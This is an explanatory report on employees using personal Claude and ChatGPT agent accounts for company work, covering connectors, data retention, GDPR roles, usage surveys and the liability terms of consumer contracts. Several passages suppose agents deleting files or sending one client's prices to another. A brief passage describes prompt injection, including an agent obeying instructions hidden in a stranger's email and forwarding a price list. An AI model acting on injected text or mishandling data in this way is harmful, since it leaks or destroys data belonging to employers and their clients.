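# Consumer AI agents at work: data protection and liability when employees use personal accounts

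## Consumer accounts, business accounts and what an agent adds

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending mail, editing files or running commands, as well as answering questions. Providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft sell agents to organisations and, through personal subscriptions, to individuals. Employees also use personal subscriptions for company work. Doing so without the employer's approval or knowledge is called shadow AI. It raises problems of data protection (what happens to the personal and confidential data that the agent handles) and liability (who pays if the agent does harm).

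An account manager at a mid-sized company might pay for Claude Pro, an individual plan from Anthropic, herself. She connects it to her work Gmail and the company's shared drive, then asks it to find every client whose contract expires next quarter and write to each of them about renewal. Setting this up takes a few minutes and saves her an afternoon. But it also gives software from a company that has never signed a contract with her employer access to client correspondence, price lists and anything else she can open with her work login.

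### Who has a contract with whom

The employee, the employer, the provider and the people whose data are in the mailbox and drive all have something at stake. This last group may include clients, colleagues or job applicants.

The employee has contracts with both her employer and Anthropic. Her employment contract usually includes a duty of confidentiality, and she accepted Anthropic's consumer terms when she opened the account. The employer also has contracts with its clients and staff, and often promises them in writing to look after their data. But Anthropic has no contract with the employer or with the clients, most of whom will never learn that Claude has read their mail. Anthropic publishes a separate privacy policy for non-users, but that is a notice rather than a contract.

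The lack of a contract between employer and provider becomes a problem when the employer wants its data back. Lawyers at the firm MoFo warned in 2025 that the provider may say its agreement is with the individual employee. Unless the employee cooperates, which is especially unlikely if she has just left for a competitor, the company may have little means of getting the account and its contents deleted.

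### The plan decides the terms

A consumer account is a free or paid AI account that an individual holds under the provider's consumer terms. A business account is one that an organisation holds under commercial terms, usually with administrator controls. Plan names and descriptions do not make the difference obvious. ChatGPT Pro and ChatGPT Plus are both individual plans, although "Pro" sounds like a product for professionals and OpenAI's *Pricing* page describes Plus as best for "advanced work and productivity".

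For the current plans of Anthropic and OpenAI, the practical differences look like this. (The retention period is how long a provider keeps prompts, files and outputs.)

| | Consumer account | Business account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude plans | Free, Pro, Max, Ultra | Team, Enterprise |
| ChatGPT plans | Free, Go, Plus, Pro | Business, Enterprise, Edu |
| Training of models on the content | User can opt out | Off by default |
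| Employer can switch connections to other services on or off | No | Yes |
| Employer can get logs of what staff did | No | Claude Enterprise; ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| Employer can set the retention period | No | Claude Enterprise; ChatGPT Enterprise |

Business accounts vary a good deal. A company on Claude Team can decide which outside services its staff connect, but Anthropic reserves audit logs and retention controls for Enterprise. Administrators of ChatGPT Business do not automatically get access to members' private conversations, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. So a small company that buys business accounts has a contract but may still struggle to reconstruct what an agent did.

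The agent can be identical under both kinds of account. Anthropic states on its legal page that the terms for Claude Code, its programming agent, and Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, depend on how someone accesses them. Its consumer terms apply to individual plans, and its commercial terms apply to Claude for Work (the Team and Enterprise plans) and the API, the interface on which developers build their own software. Two colleagues could therefore run the same agent on the same folder, make the same mistake, and leave their employer in quite different legal positions. Reimbursing an employee for an individual plan does not help, because the terms depend on the plan, regardless of who pays for it.

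Staff who already have a business account may still use a personal one, partly because individuals often get new agent features early. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Cowork opened to Max subscribers on 12 January 2026 and to Pro subscribers four days later. Pro and Max subscribers were also the first to get control of the user's own computer, in March, and Claude Duet, which Anthropic describes as a proactive agent, in October. In September Anthropic began to merge Cowork into ordinary conversations on those two plans, so subscribers no longer have to choose an agent mode. OpenAI introduced its counterpart, ChatGPT Work, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes, Pro subscribers were in the first wave on web and mobile, while Enterprise workspaces began with a two-week preview during which the agent was off by default.

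### Standing access

An employee using a chatbot chooses which company data to send to the provider by pasting or uploading them. An agent usually works through a connector, which links the AI account to another service such as Gmail. Once the connector is set up, the employee no longer selects each piece of data that the provider receives.

Connectors for Google accounts rely on OAuth, a standard that lets one service access another without learning the user's password. The account manager clicks "connect", signs in to Google with her work account and approves a list of permissions. Google then issues a digital token, which the AI service presents each time it reads or changes something. The token works until it expires or someone revokes it. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can reach the files and mail that her Google account can reach, and no more. That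 can still expose a lot of data if she has ten years of client mail and access to every shared folder.

An employer's control over these connections depends on its office software and how it is configured. Google Workspace, Google's office suite for organisations, by default lets staff sign in to any third-party app, which can then request any data the administrator has not restricted. Administrators can see which apps staff have connected, how many people use each and what permissions each requested, typically within a day or two, and can block an app. An employer on the default settings therefore has to check this information to discover the account manager's connection.

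With Microsoft's office suite, by contrast, a senior administrator must consent once for the whole organisation before anyone can link a work account to Claude, even from a consumer plan, according to Anthropic's *Connect to Microsoft 365*. This prevents employees from linking personal Claude accounts until the administrator consents. But because the consent covers the whole organisation, a company that grants it for its own Claude business account may also let employees connect their personal ones.

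OpenAI offers a block on the AI provider's side that can stop employees from using a work address to connect apps to a personal ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* gives the example of Alice, an Acme employee who opens her personal ChatGPT and tries to connect an app with her Acme address. The connection fails, and she has to switch to Acme's workspace, because Acme is an Enterprise customer that verified its web domain and asked OpenAI's support staff to turn on the restriction for particular apps. Connections that Alice made earlier would stay in place. Acme could not use this block if it were not an OpenAI customer.

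Once an agent has access, it can also start work while the user is away. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that run whenever a new message arrives in Gmail or a Slack channel. A client's Sunday message to an account manager may therefore trigger the manager's personal agent before she has seen it.

### Actions, and who approves them

Claude can send, reply to and forward mail in Gmail, and can share, move and trash files in Google Drive. Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026) reported the sending and file management features as new in August 2026. By default, Claude asks for approval before each of these actions.

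In a Team or Enterprise account, the organisation's owners decide whether members may let Claude act without asking first, whereas an employee with a consumer account decides alone. For example, a subscriber on an individual plan can set a tool in the Microsoft 365 connector to "Always allow", and Claude will then use it without asking each time. The subscriber can also choose a mode in which Claude goes ahead unless an automated check flags the action as risky, though Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

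According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, eligible personal accounts may get an "Always allow" button for app actions, except those that need extra safety review. Members of a managed workspace do not get it as a lasting permission. A ChatGPT agent can therefore run with fewer interruptions in a personal account, where the employer has the least control. The difference is smaller at Anthropic, which also makes its automatic mode available to business customers unless an owner turns it off.

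### Copies left behind

An agent that reads a mailbox also copies parts of it. Anthropic stores what Claude fetches from Gmail or Drive on its servers with the chat. The user can remove this data by deleting the chat, but the employer cannot. If the account manager later loses access to a document, say because she has changed jobs, Claude removes the preview, but Anthropic keeps the conversation history. At OpenAI, disconnecting an app ends future access through that connection but does not delete existing chats, saved files or memories (notes that ChatGPT keeps about a user for later conversations). A detail from a client's email can therefore remain in a personal account after the employee has disconnected the app and left the job.

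When Cowork runs locally, it stores the conversation history on the employee's computer, where Anthropic's standard retention periods do not apply. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, administrators cannot centrally delete this history, though Enterprise customers can retrieve it. If an employee uses a personal account on her own laptop, her employer can neither delete nor retrieve the history without her help.

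Agents that operate a web browser produce screenshots as well as text. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company uses Plus and Pro users' data, including screenshots from the agent's browser, to provide the service, maintain safety and, if the user has opted in, improve its models. A screenshot of a customer database contains everything on the screen, including records unrelated to the task.

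### Leaking data and damaging data

Using a personal agent account at work can lead to two kinds of harm, leaks and damage. A leak happens when data reach someone who should not have them. Claude might forward one client's prices to another, or share a folder with an outside address. In a wider sense, a leak may already have happened when client mail reached Anthropic without the employer's permission. Damage happens when an agent destroys or alters data, for example by trashing a folder that it took for duplicates or overwriting the only correct version of a spreadsheet.

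A company with good backups can often undo damage to its data, and the loss falls first on the company. A leak cannot be undone, and it harms the people the data describe, who may then have claims against the employer. An outsider can try to cause either harm by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. Anthropic tells Cowork's business customers that the risk of such attacks is "non-zero" despite its safeguards, and advises users not to give the agent access to files with sensitive information, which is hard to follow if the agent can read a work mailbox.

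### The legal vocabulary

Disputes over who is responsible for these harms depend on a few terms. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, the controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The account manager's employer is the controller of the client data in its mailbox. A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions, as an outside payroll firm does. The GDPR requires the two to have a contract, called a data processing agreement, that sets out what the processor may do with the data.

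A business account fits this scheme because the employer is the controller, Anthropic is the processor, and Anthropic supplies the data processing agreement with its commercial terms. A consumer account does not fit, because Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025) treats Anthropic as a controller in its own right when people use Claude as consumers "for personal use". The account manager is using Claude for work, and her clients never chose to deal with Anthropic. Their data have still moved from a controller they know to a company that regards itself as another controller, with no agreement between the two.

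An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs. If a client sued the employer over a leak, and the provider had indemnified the employer against such claims, the provider would pay. A liability cap is a contract clause that limits how much one party has to pay the other. With a cap of €1,000 and a loss of €200,000, the injured party bears €199,000, even if the other side was plainly at fault, unless a court sets the cap aside.

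Both clauses ordinarily apply only between the parties to the contract. An employer that never signed a provider's commercial terms cannot normally rely on an indemnity in them. The cap in the consumer terms limits what the employee can recover. It is much less clear whether the cap also limits a non-contractual claim by the employer, such as one for negligence.

Suppose the account manager's agent sends one client's prices to another, or deletes everything in the shared folder. She has a contract with the provider but has probably lost little herself. Her employer has suffered the loss but has no contract with the provider. The clients may not know that an agent was involved. Who is liable for the harm, to whom, and up to what amount?

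## How often employees use personal AI accounts for work

Employees commonly use personal AI accounts for work. In the best survey on the subject, half of the Americans who used AI substantially for their jobs relied entirely on a personal subscription or a free service. The number of employees who use agents on consumer accounts for company work is unknown, because the available studies mostly count chatbot use or do not separate it from agent use.

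### What workers report

In March, Ipsos (2026) polled 2,021 US adults for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Ipsos recruits its panel from randomly selected addresses instead of letting people sign up, so the results should represent the population better than an ordinary online poll. It asked 373 employed people who had used AI in the past week, at least as much for work as for private purposes, whether their employer paid for or provided the service. Half had used only their own subscription or a service without a subscription, a third had used a service from their employer, and 11% had used both. So about 61% did at least some of their work on a personal account, with a margin of error of roughly five percentage points.

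Ipsos did not ask this question of employees who use AI mainly in their private lives but occasionally paste in a client's email. The question also does not distinguish free accounts from paid ones. Epoch AI changed the wording in July and again in October, according to its *Polling on AI usage* (2026), so the three polls cannot show whether personal use is rising or falling.

A smaller survey from July 2026 had a result close to that of Ipsos. Kolmogorov Law, a Californian business litigation firm, commissioned it from the online platform Pollfish, which questioned 500 working US adults. According to KQ2's *Nearly 2 in 5 US workers have put company information*, a syndicated article that the law firm produced, 57.6% used AI tools for work and 36.8% did so at least partly through a personal account. Personal-account users were therefore 64% of those who used AI for work.

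In the same survey, 38% said they had entered work information into a personal account that their employer does not control. Internal emails, memos or documents were the most common (23% of all respondents), followed by financial or sales figures (12.4%), customer information (11.8%), contracts or legal documents (11.4%) and information about staff (10.6%). When asked what they would do with such an account on leaving a job, 16.2% said they would keep it as it was, 19% said they would ask their employer, and 31.6% had never thought about it.

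The research and advisory firm Gartner reports a much higher figure from a survey of 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in the first quarter of 2026. Among those whose employers give them AI tools, 88% also use personal ones for business tasks (Gartner, 2026). Gartner's announcement does not give the wording of the question or say how often people did this, so someone who tried a personal chatbot once for a work task may be counted the same as someone who uses one all day.

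*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from Project NANDA at MIT that is still cited, found that only 40% of companies had bought an AI subscription, while workers at over 90% regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. The 90% is a share of companies, not of employees. The report drew on interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences. Its figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the sample was small and many business accounts have been opened since.

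### What monitoring software records

Some security companies can observe AI use directly, because their customers install monitoring software in employees' browsers. Harmonic Security's *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026) analysed 1,935,247 minutes of AI sessions from seven weeks ending in April 2026. A language model classified each conversation as business, personal or ambiguous. Business use made up 64.5% of activity on personal accounts, while 45.6% of all personal use took place on enterprise plans that employers paid for.

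People often misunderstand the 64.5% figure, partly because of how Harmonic Security announced it. The headline of its press release, *Employees Use Their Personal AI Accounts for Work 64% of the Time*, could mean that employees use a personal account for 64% of their AI work. *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) repeated the ambiguous wording. Turner's headline, *64.5% of Personal AI Use is Work-Related, Study Finds*, is closer to the original. In *Employees Are Misusing AI tools at Work*, Harmonic's chief executive, Paterson (2026), first described the figure correctly but later wrote of "64% of business use taking place on personal accounts".

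Harmonic's own totals rule out the second version, in which 64% of business use was on personal accounts. Business use made up 74.6% of all minutes in the study, so 64% of it would be about 48% of all minutes. Business use is 64.5% of the activity on personal accounts, so the other 35.5% would add a further 26% of all minutes. But personal and ambiguous use across all accounts, including employers' accounts, came to only 25.4%. The same totals imply that personal accounts carried at most about 47% of business use, and that much only if every ambiguous minute was on a personal account. Harmonic's warning that companies cover a minority of the work if they govern only their own accounts therefore does not fit its data.

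Business use made up a larger share of activity on paid personal plans than on free ones. Excluding ambiguous minutes, it accounted for 75.5% of activity on Claude Pro and 71.2% on ChatGPT Plus, compared with 67.2% on Claude's free plan and 60.6% on ChatGPT's. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) found a similar pattern in the March poll, where 58% of employed AI users who paid for their own subscription used AI at least as much for work as for private purposes, compared with 38% of those on free plans.

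Harmonic Security found that the share of AI use on enterprise plans also varied by department, from 81% in legal and governance to 39% in sales and marketing and 18% in operations. An account manager with her own Claude subscription therefore works in one of the departments where employers are least likely to see all AI use.

The other large set of observations comes from LayerX, a browser security company that Akamai has since bought. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) states that 47.11% of AI conversations at LayerX's customers took place under personal identities, meaning that the employee had not logged in with a work account. The rest used a work login, but 14.4% of those were on a personal licence, so consumer terms still applied. In total, roughly 55% of conversations took place outside a business licence, assuming that employees using a personal identity were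 also on a personal plan.

LayerX counted all AI conversations in the workplace browser, so the 55% includes conversations about recipes and holiday plans as well as client contracts. It found sensitive data in 6.48% of conversations, most often personal data such as names, phone numbers or customer records, according to PPC Land's *Nearly half of enterprise AI runs on personal accounts, study finds*. The 6.48% covers both business and personal accounts.

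### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread, from 37% to over 90%, comes from dividing by different things.

| Source | Figure | Share of what | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 61% | US workers who use AI at least as much for work as privately | Epoch AI, a research organisation |
| KQ2 | 36.8% | All US workers in the survey | Kolmogorov Law, a litigation firm |
| Gartner | 88% | Employees whose employer provides AI tools | Gartner, which sells advice to executives |
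| Project NANDA | Over 90% | Companies | A research project at MIT |
| Harmonic Security | 64.5% | Activity on personal accounts | Harmonic, which sells AI monitoring |
| Akamai | 47.11% | AI conversations at work | Akamai, which sells browser security |

The share of employees reported to use personal AI tools depends heavily on which employees are counted. In a survey of 574 people in Australia, Gartner (2026) found that 38% of employees are expected to use AI in their jobs, and that 86% of this group also use personal tools. That amounts to about 33% of all employees, or 28% if the 86% refers only to those who also have tools from their employer. The true share could be higher, because some employees who aren't expected to use AI may use personal accounts too.

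Counting conversations instead of people gives the heaviest users the most weight. At LayerX's customers, half of the users had 12 conversations or fewer, while the top 5% had at least 144 each. Only 18% of employees used AI in a given week. A few heavy users with personal subscriptions could therefore account for much of the 47.11%.

Surveys depend on what people know and are willing to admit. An employee whose company bans AI has a reason to deny using it. Another may wrongly believe she has a business account because she logs in with her work email address. Another weakness of Kolmogorov Law's sample is that it includes self-employed people, who may have no employer to keep information from.

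Monitoring avoids these problems but has its own limitations. Harmonic sees personal accounts only on computers that the employer manages or that run Harmonic's software, which leaves out private phones and laptops. Harmonic reports a total of 658 hours of AI use a day and an average of 34.6 hours per organisation, which implies a sample of only about 19 organisations. All of them are presumably Harmonic's customers. Staff at companies that pay for AI monitoring may use personal accounts more than staff elsewhere, if the companies bought it because this was already happening, or less, if these are unusually careful companies that gave everyone a business account early.

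Most of the sponsors also sell something that a high figure makes more attractive. In its *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026), LayerX promises readers both the risks and the controls to deal with them. Akamai's announcement, *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026), appeared under a banner advertising the purchase of LayerX. Kolmogorov Law is a business litigation firm, and its article dwells on the legal risks of sharing company data, which can lead to the sort of dispute it handles. The Epoch AI poll deserves more trust because Epoch AI has no monitoring software to sell and Ipsos published the full questions with the number of people who answered each. The other sponsors' interests don't make their figures false.

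These figures also do not measure shadow AI exactly, because some employers allow personal accounts or have never addressed them. In Kolmogorov Law's survey, 35.8% of workers said their employer had a clear written policy on what they may share with AI tools. Another 40% said there was none, and the rest did not know.

### Agents are mostly missing from the data

None of these studies reports how many employees use an agent for work from a personal account. Akamai devotes a chapter to the risks of agents but does not count how many are in use. The closest survey figure is from the March poll, in which 9% of AI users said they had used a system that completed tasks autonomously. Ipsos did not ask whether they used it for work or whose account they used.

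Only 0.16% of users at LayerX's customers had used a connector, according to LayerX data reported by PPC Land, but those users averaged 4.5 connectors each. ChatGPT connections to SharePoint and Outlook were among the most common. This suggests that standing access to company systems was still rare in the companies LayerX observed, but that the few people who set it up gave the AI service broad access.

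The 0.16% figure is probably too low for the end of 2026. LayerX published its report in May, before OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work and before Claude could send mail from Gmail. Browser-monitoring software may also miss agents that run as programs on the computer, such as Claude Code. The figure does not separate personal accounts from business ones.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed adults. Of these, 20% said that AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The survey shows that people are giving AI more substantial work, but not how much of that work involves agents, since a chatbot that summarises documents can take over a colleague's task without access to any company system.

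### Why employees use their own accounts

Many employees have no business AI account. In an Ipsos poll for Google, only 27% of US workers said their organisation provided AI tools. Employees whose organisation provides none have to find their own if they want to use AI for work.

Gartner reports that employees who have a business account still use personal tools "often to save time", and its Australian respondents also mentioned more complex tasks. People who used both kinds of tool were 1.7 times as likely to report significant time savings as those who used only their employer's, and 2.2 times as likely in Australia. These ratios do not prove that the personal tools saved the time, since someone keen enough on AI to pay for a second account may get more out of any tool.

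Harmonic suggests a more mundane reason, which is that the personal account is already open, with the employee's earlier chats and browser extensions in place. This is the company's interpretation, since it observed sessions and did not interview anyone. But it fits the finding that employees used different tools for much the same mix of tasks, and it would also explain why so much private use ends up on employers' accounts.

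Epoch AI suggests that some workers may move to a paid plan after reaching the limits of a free one, though its poll did not test this. The early release of agent features to individual subscribers could also attract workers, but no survey here asked about it. If convenience and better features are the main reasons employees use personal accounts, buying business accounts will not by itself stop them. Everyone in Gartner's 88% already had tools from their employer.

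## What consumer terms say about an agent's mistakes: Anthropic and OpenAI

An employee who uses a personal account for company work is bound by consumer terms that her employer has probably never read. Those terms make her responsible for what the agent does and limit the provider's liability to six months of subscription fees at Anthropic or twelve at OpenAI. On a $20 monthly plan, she could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI after a $50,000 loss.

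Her exact rights depend on where she lives. Anthropic's general *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025, as did a separate version for consumers in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, apply everywhere except the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, where OpenAI uses a different contract. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November 2026, add rules for particular features, including agents.

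### Responsibility for what Claude does

Anthropic uses the word "Actions" for what Claude does on a user's behalf based on the user's "Inputs", meaning what the user gives Claude. Actions include manipulating software, processing data and interacting with other systems. If Claude sends a renewal letter from the account manager's Gmail or moves a client's folder to the trash, that is an Action. Under Anthropic's general terms, the account manager is responsible for all Actions and for everything else that happens under her account.

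Anthropic added this wording as Claude turned from a chatbot into an agent. Anthropic's European *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024), dated May 2024, made users responsible for their prompts and for activity under their accounts. The current European terms mention actions, which the 2024 version did not.

The account manager also agrees that Actions may contain errors or may not "operate as you intended", and that she should not rely on them without confirming their accuracy herself. That is reasonable advice for a chatbot's answer, which she can read before using, but with an agent it helps only if she checks before the agent acts. If she has set a tool to "Always allow", she may not see a mistaken email until after the client has received it.

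It is less clear whether the definition covers what an agent does when a prompt injection manipulates it. Suppose Claude obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email and forwards a price list. The account manager could argue that this was not an Action, because it was based on the stranger's text rather than on her inputs. But Anthropic could reply that she is responsible for all activity under her account, whether or not it is an Action. It could add that the email is third-party content, which she uses at her own risk under its terms. A court might still hesitate to hold her to these terms if she had no way of noticing the attack.

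She can breach the terms even if the agent works perfectly. By submitting inputs, she warrants (promises by contract) that she has all the rights and permissions needed for Anthropic to process them and for Claude to connect to other services and take Actions. If her employer never allowed her to give client mail to Anthropic, that promise is probably untrue from the moment she connects her work Gmail. OpenAI requires a similar promise about inputs.

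### Dots and section 14 of OpenAI's service terms

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presented dots in September 2026 as "always-on agents". A dot is an assistant with its own computer in the cloud, so it can keep working after the user closes ChatGPT. The user gives it a standing assignment, and it monitors the relevant websites or inboxes, then reports back or acts. Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) reports that, with permission, a dot can also log in to websites with the user's saved passwords. OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses so that people can copy them into conversations.

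Individuals originally needed ChatGPT Pro to get a dot. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus worldwide and made them available in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises them for use at home and at work. Any employee with a $20 subscription can now have an agent that works around the clock.

Section 14 of the service terms, on "Dots and Agentic Features", makes the user responsible for the actions a dot takes and the content it shares on her behalf. She decides what access, authority and instructions to give it. She must also oversee it in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, by giving clear instructions, setting limits and reviewing what it does and writes. For purchases, she needs permission to use any account or payment method she provides, and she is responsible for the transactions.

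The duty of oversight is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promotion of dots as assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". An account manager might let a dot answer routine client questions overnight so that she doesn't have to read every reply first. If the dot sends one client another's discount, OpenAI can point out that section 14 required her to review its communications. She could answer that the section only requires oversight appropriate to the task, and that nobody reviews routine mail line by line. It is unclear who would win, but the clause at least lets OpenAI blame the agent's mistake on inadequate supervision.

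Under Section 14, she could still argue that OpenAI keeps a share of the responsibility if a defect in the dot itself caused the harm. The section makes users "responsible" for a dot's actions, whereas a separate section on apps makes them "solely responsible" for the actions they take through services connected to ChatGPT. Her argument would be stronger if the dot acted on its own cloud computer than if it sent the mail through a Gmail connection, because in the Gmail case OpenAI would also rely on the section about apps.

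### Losses that the providers exclude

Both companies provide their services "as is", with no guarantee of quality beyond what the law requires. Anthropic applies this to Claude's Actions as well as its answers, and disclaims any warranty of accuracy, reliability, security or privacy. OpenAI does not warrant that content will be "secure or not lost or altered". So an employee whose agent deletes a folder can't simply argue that the provider promised it wouldn't. She needs another ground, such as negligence or a right the law gives her regardless of the contract.

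Both contracts rule out much of what an employee could claim. OpenAI excludes indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits, goodwill and data. A direct loss is roughly one that follows naturally from the fault, such as the cost of recovering a deleted file. An indirect loss depends on further circumstances, such as a deal that fell through because the file was missing. OpenAI's wording is ambiguous about data. It can mean that OpenAI never pays for lost data, or only that it doesn't pay when the loss is indirect. The difference could decide whether an employee whose agent has wiped a shared drive has a claim worth anything.

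Anthropic's general terms go further and also exclude direct damages, on any legal theory, as far as the law allows. Read literally, the terms mean Anthropic would owe nothing. The liability cap that follows is in effect a fallback in case a court refuses to enforce the full exclusion.

### What the caps are worth

Anthropic caps its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the six months before the claim first arose. OpenAI caps its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid over twelve months for the service that caused the problem.

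The price of the plan therefore matters. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month and ChatGPT Pro starts at $100, as Keverenge reported in December. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* that OpenAI also introduced a $500 monthly plan in September. The table applies both formulas to these prices, and to an intermediate price of $200, for a user who has paid for at least a year and then causes a loss of $50,000.

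| Monthly price | Anthropic's cap | Loss above the cap | OpenAI's cap | Loss above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $100 | $49,900 | $100 | $49,900 |
| $20 | $120 | $49,880 | $240 | $49,760 |
| $100 | $600 | $49,400 | $1,200 | $48,800 |
| $200 | $1,200 | $48,800 | $2,400 | $47,600 |
| $500 | $3,000 | $47,000 | $6,000 | $44,000 |

To raise the cap to $50,000, she would have to pay about $8,300 a month to Anthropic or $4,200 to OpenAI. New subscribers have lower caps than the table shows. After three months at $20 a month, a subscriber has paid only $60, so the $100 minimum applies at both companies. Anthropic's cap is also a total for all claims, so a user whose agent causes two accidents may not get $120 for each.

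These amounts are maximums, and a user must prove a valid claim to recover anything. Under OpenAI's terms, she would usually have to do so in individual arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court, unless she opted out within 30 days of creating her account. She may use a small claims court instead, which is probably the sensible choice for $240. The terms also bar her from joining a class action, the usual way of making small claims worth a lawyer's time.

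The $50,000 loss would usually be her employer's, although the employer might try to recover some of it from her. Anthropic caps its liability "to you", meaning the account holder, and OpenAI caps its liability "under these Terms". Neither phrase clearly covers a negligence claim by an employer that never accepted the terms, so such an employer might avoid the cap. It would still have to show that the provider owed it a duty of care, without a contract to rely on.

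### Who pays if a third party sues

Suppose Claude sends one client's prices to a competitor, and the client sues both the employer and Anthropic. Under Anthropic's general terms, the account manager must indemnify Anthropic, including for reasonable legal fees. This covers any claim related to her use of Claude, Claude's Actions, a breach of the terms or a violation of someone else's rights. Anthropic may also take over the defence with lawyers of its choice, and she must cooperate.

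The cap does not protect her, because it limits only what Anthropic owes. If Anthropic spent $30,000 defending the client's lawsuit, it could in principle demand the full amount from her, even though it would never owe her more than $120. Anthropic might not want to be seen doing that, since it depends on millions of individual subscribers, and a court might refuse to enforce the indemnity clause against a consumer. But the clause gives Anthropic a strong position if an injured client brings the company into a dispute.

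OpenAI asks for an indemnity only "if you are a business or organization", and only for third-party claims. An employee who uses ChatGPT Plus on her own behalf therefore owes none. Her employer might owe one if it turned out to be the real customer.

### Who the customer is when an employee signs up

One sentence in OpenAI's terms covers an employee who uses her account for her employer. It requires anyone who creates an account or uses the services "on behalf of another person or entity" to have the authority to accept the terms for that person or entity.

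Because the sentence covers use as well as registration, it can apply to an account that she opened for private reasons and only later began to use at work. There are three ways to read her position:

- She acts for herself, even when the task is for her job. She is then the only customer, and her employer has no contract with OpenAI.
- She acts for her employer and has authority to accept the terms. Her employer is then OpenAI's customer under the consumer terms.
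- She acts for her employer without authority. Her employer is normally not bound, and she has broken the terms.

For shadow AI, the last reading often fits the facts best, though OpenAI would have little reason to insist on it outside a dispute. Under ordinary agency law, an employee can bind her employer if it authorised her to, or if its own conduct led the other side to believe that it had. An employer that has never heard of the account has done neither. OpenAI may suspend or delete an account whose holder has breached the terms, and the company could then lose the work in it.

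An employer that encourages the practice, however, may be bound by the consumer terms itself. For example, a small firm that tells ten employees to subscribe to ChatGPT Plus and claim the cost as an expense has arguably authorised them to accept the terms on its behalf. The firm would then have a contract with OpenAI, but that contract would cap OpenAI's liability at $240 per account, provide the service "as is" and require arbitration. The firm would also have to indemnify OpenAI, which individual users do not. In a dispute over a leak, it could be better off without a contract.

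Anthropic's general terms also seem to be written with some business customers in mind. The user's indemnity covers misconduct by "you or your employees or agents", which would make little sense if every user were a private individual. And Anthropic states that its commercial terms do not cover Claude.ai or Claude Pro, whether the user is an individual or an entity.

Both providers also forbid users to share their login details or make their account available to anyone else. If an employer asks an employee for her password after an incident to find out what an agent did, she would breach her contract with the provider by handing it over. It is safer to ask her to export the relevant conversations herself.

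### What business customers of OpenAI get

A company with a business account has its own contract, so it can bring its own claim if the service fails. But OpenAI assigns it responsibility for agents much as it does an individual. The service terms apply to both business and consumer agreements, and override them if they conflict. Section 14 therefore makes a company responsible for what its employees' dots do. OpenAI now enables dots by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, as it announced in December, so a company may take on this responsibility without deciding to.

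Even if a large customer has negotiated a clause that makes OpenAI responsible for an agent's errors, section 14 would override that clause where the two conflict, unless the customer also changed the rule on which document prevails.

OpenAI indemnifies business customers but not individuals. Under the service terms, the indemnity includes claims that the customer's use or distribution of ChatGPT's output infringes someone's intellectual property, for example because a generated text copies a protected work. A customer loses this protection if it had no right to use the input that produced the output, ignored relevant safety features, modified the output, or combined it with non-OpenAI products.

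This indemnity offers little protection against the harms agents tend to cause. If a dot deletes a company's files, the loss is the company's own and nobody is suing over intellectual property. If a dot sends a client's prices to the wrong person, the client would most likely complain of a breach of confidence or of data protection law. The client might call the price list a trade secret, which would bring the case closer to intellectual property, but OpenAI could then ask whether the company had the right to put the list into ChatGPT.

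In its service terms, OpenAI promises the output indemnity to API customers and to customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare. The terms don't list ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller companies. OpenAI also excludes alpha, beta, preview and early-access features from any indemnity. New agent features often start out that way, as ChatGPT Work did for Enterprise customers in July, so a company often has no indemnity when it has the least experience with the agent.

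### Anthropic's European ban on business use

In Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the EEA and Switzerland, the user agrees not to use the services "for any commercial or business purposes". Anthropic's general terms don't contain this rule. The same sentence was already in the version of 13 May 2024, and Anthropic kept it when it rewrote other parts of the terms in October 2025 to cover agents.

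An account manager in Munich who connects Claude Pro to her work mailbox is therefore breaking her contract with Anthropic, even if her employer approves. An account manager in Chicago can do the same without breaking hers, as long as she has permission to share the data. Anthropic's general terms restrict only trial access to "personal, non-commercial use", which suggests that paying subscribers may use Claude for business.

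The ban fits poorly with what Anthropic sells, since Pro and Max subscribers can use both Cowork and Claude Code. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which applies to individual users and companies, does not categorically prohibit use by any industry or line of business. Harmonic Security monitored employees and found that most of their clearly classifiable activity on Claude Pro was work. If European subscribers behave similarly, many of them break the rule every day.

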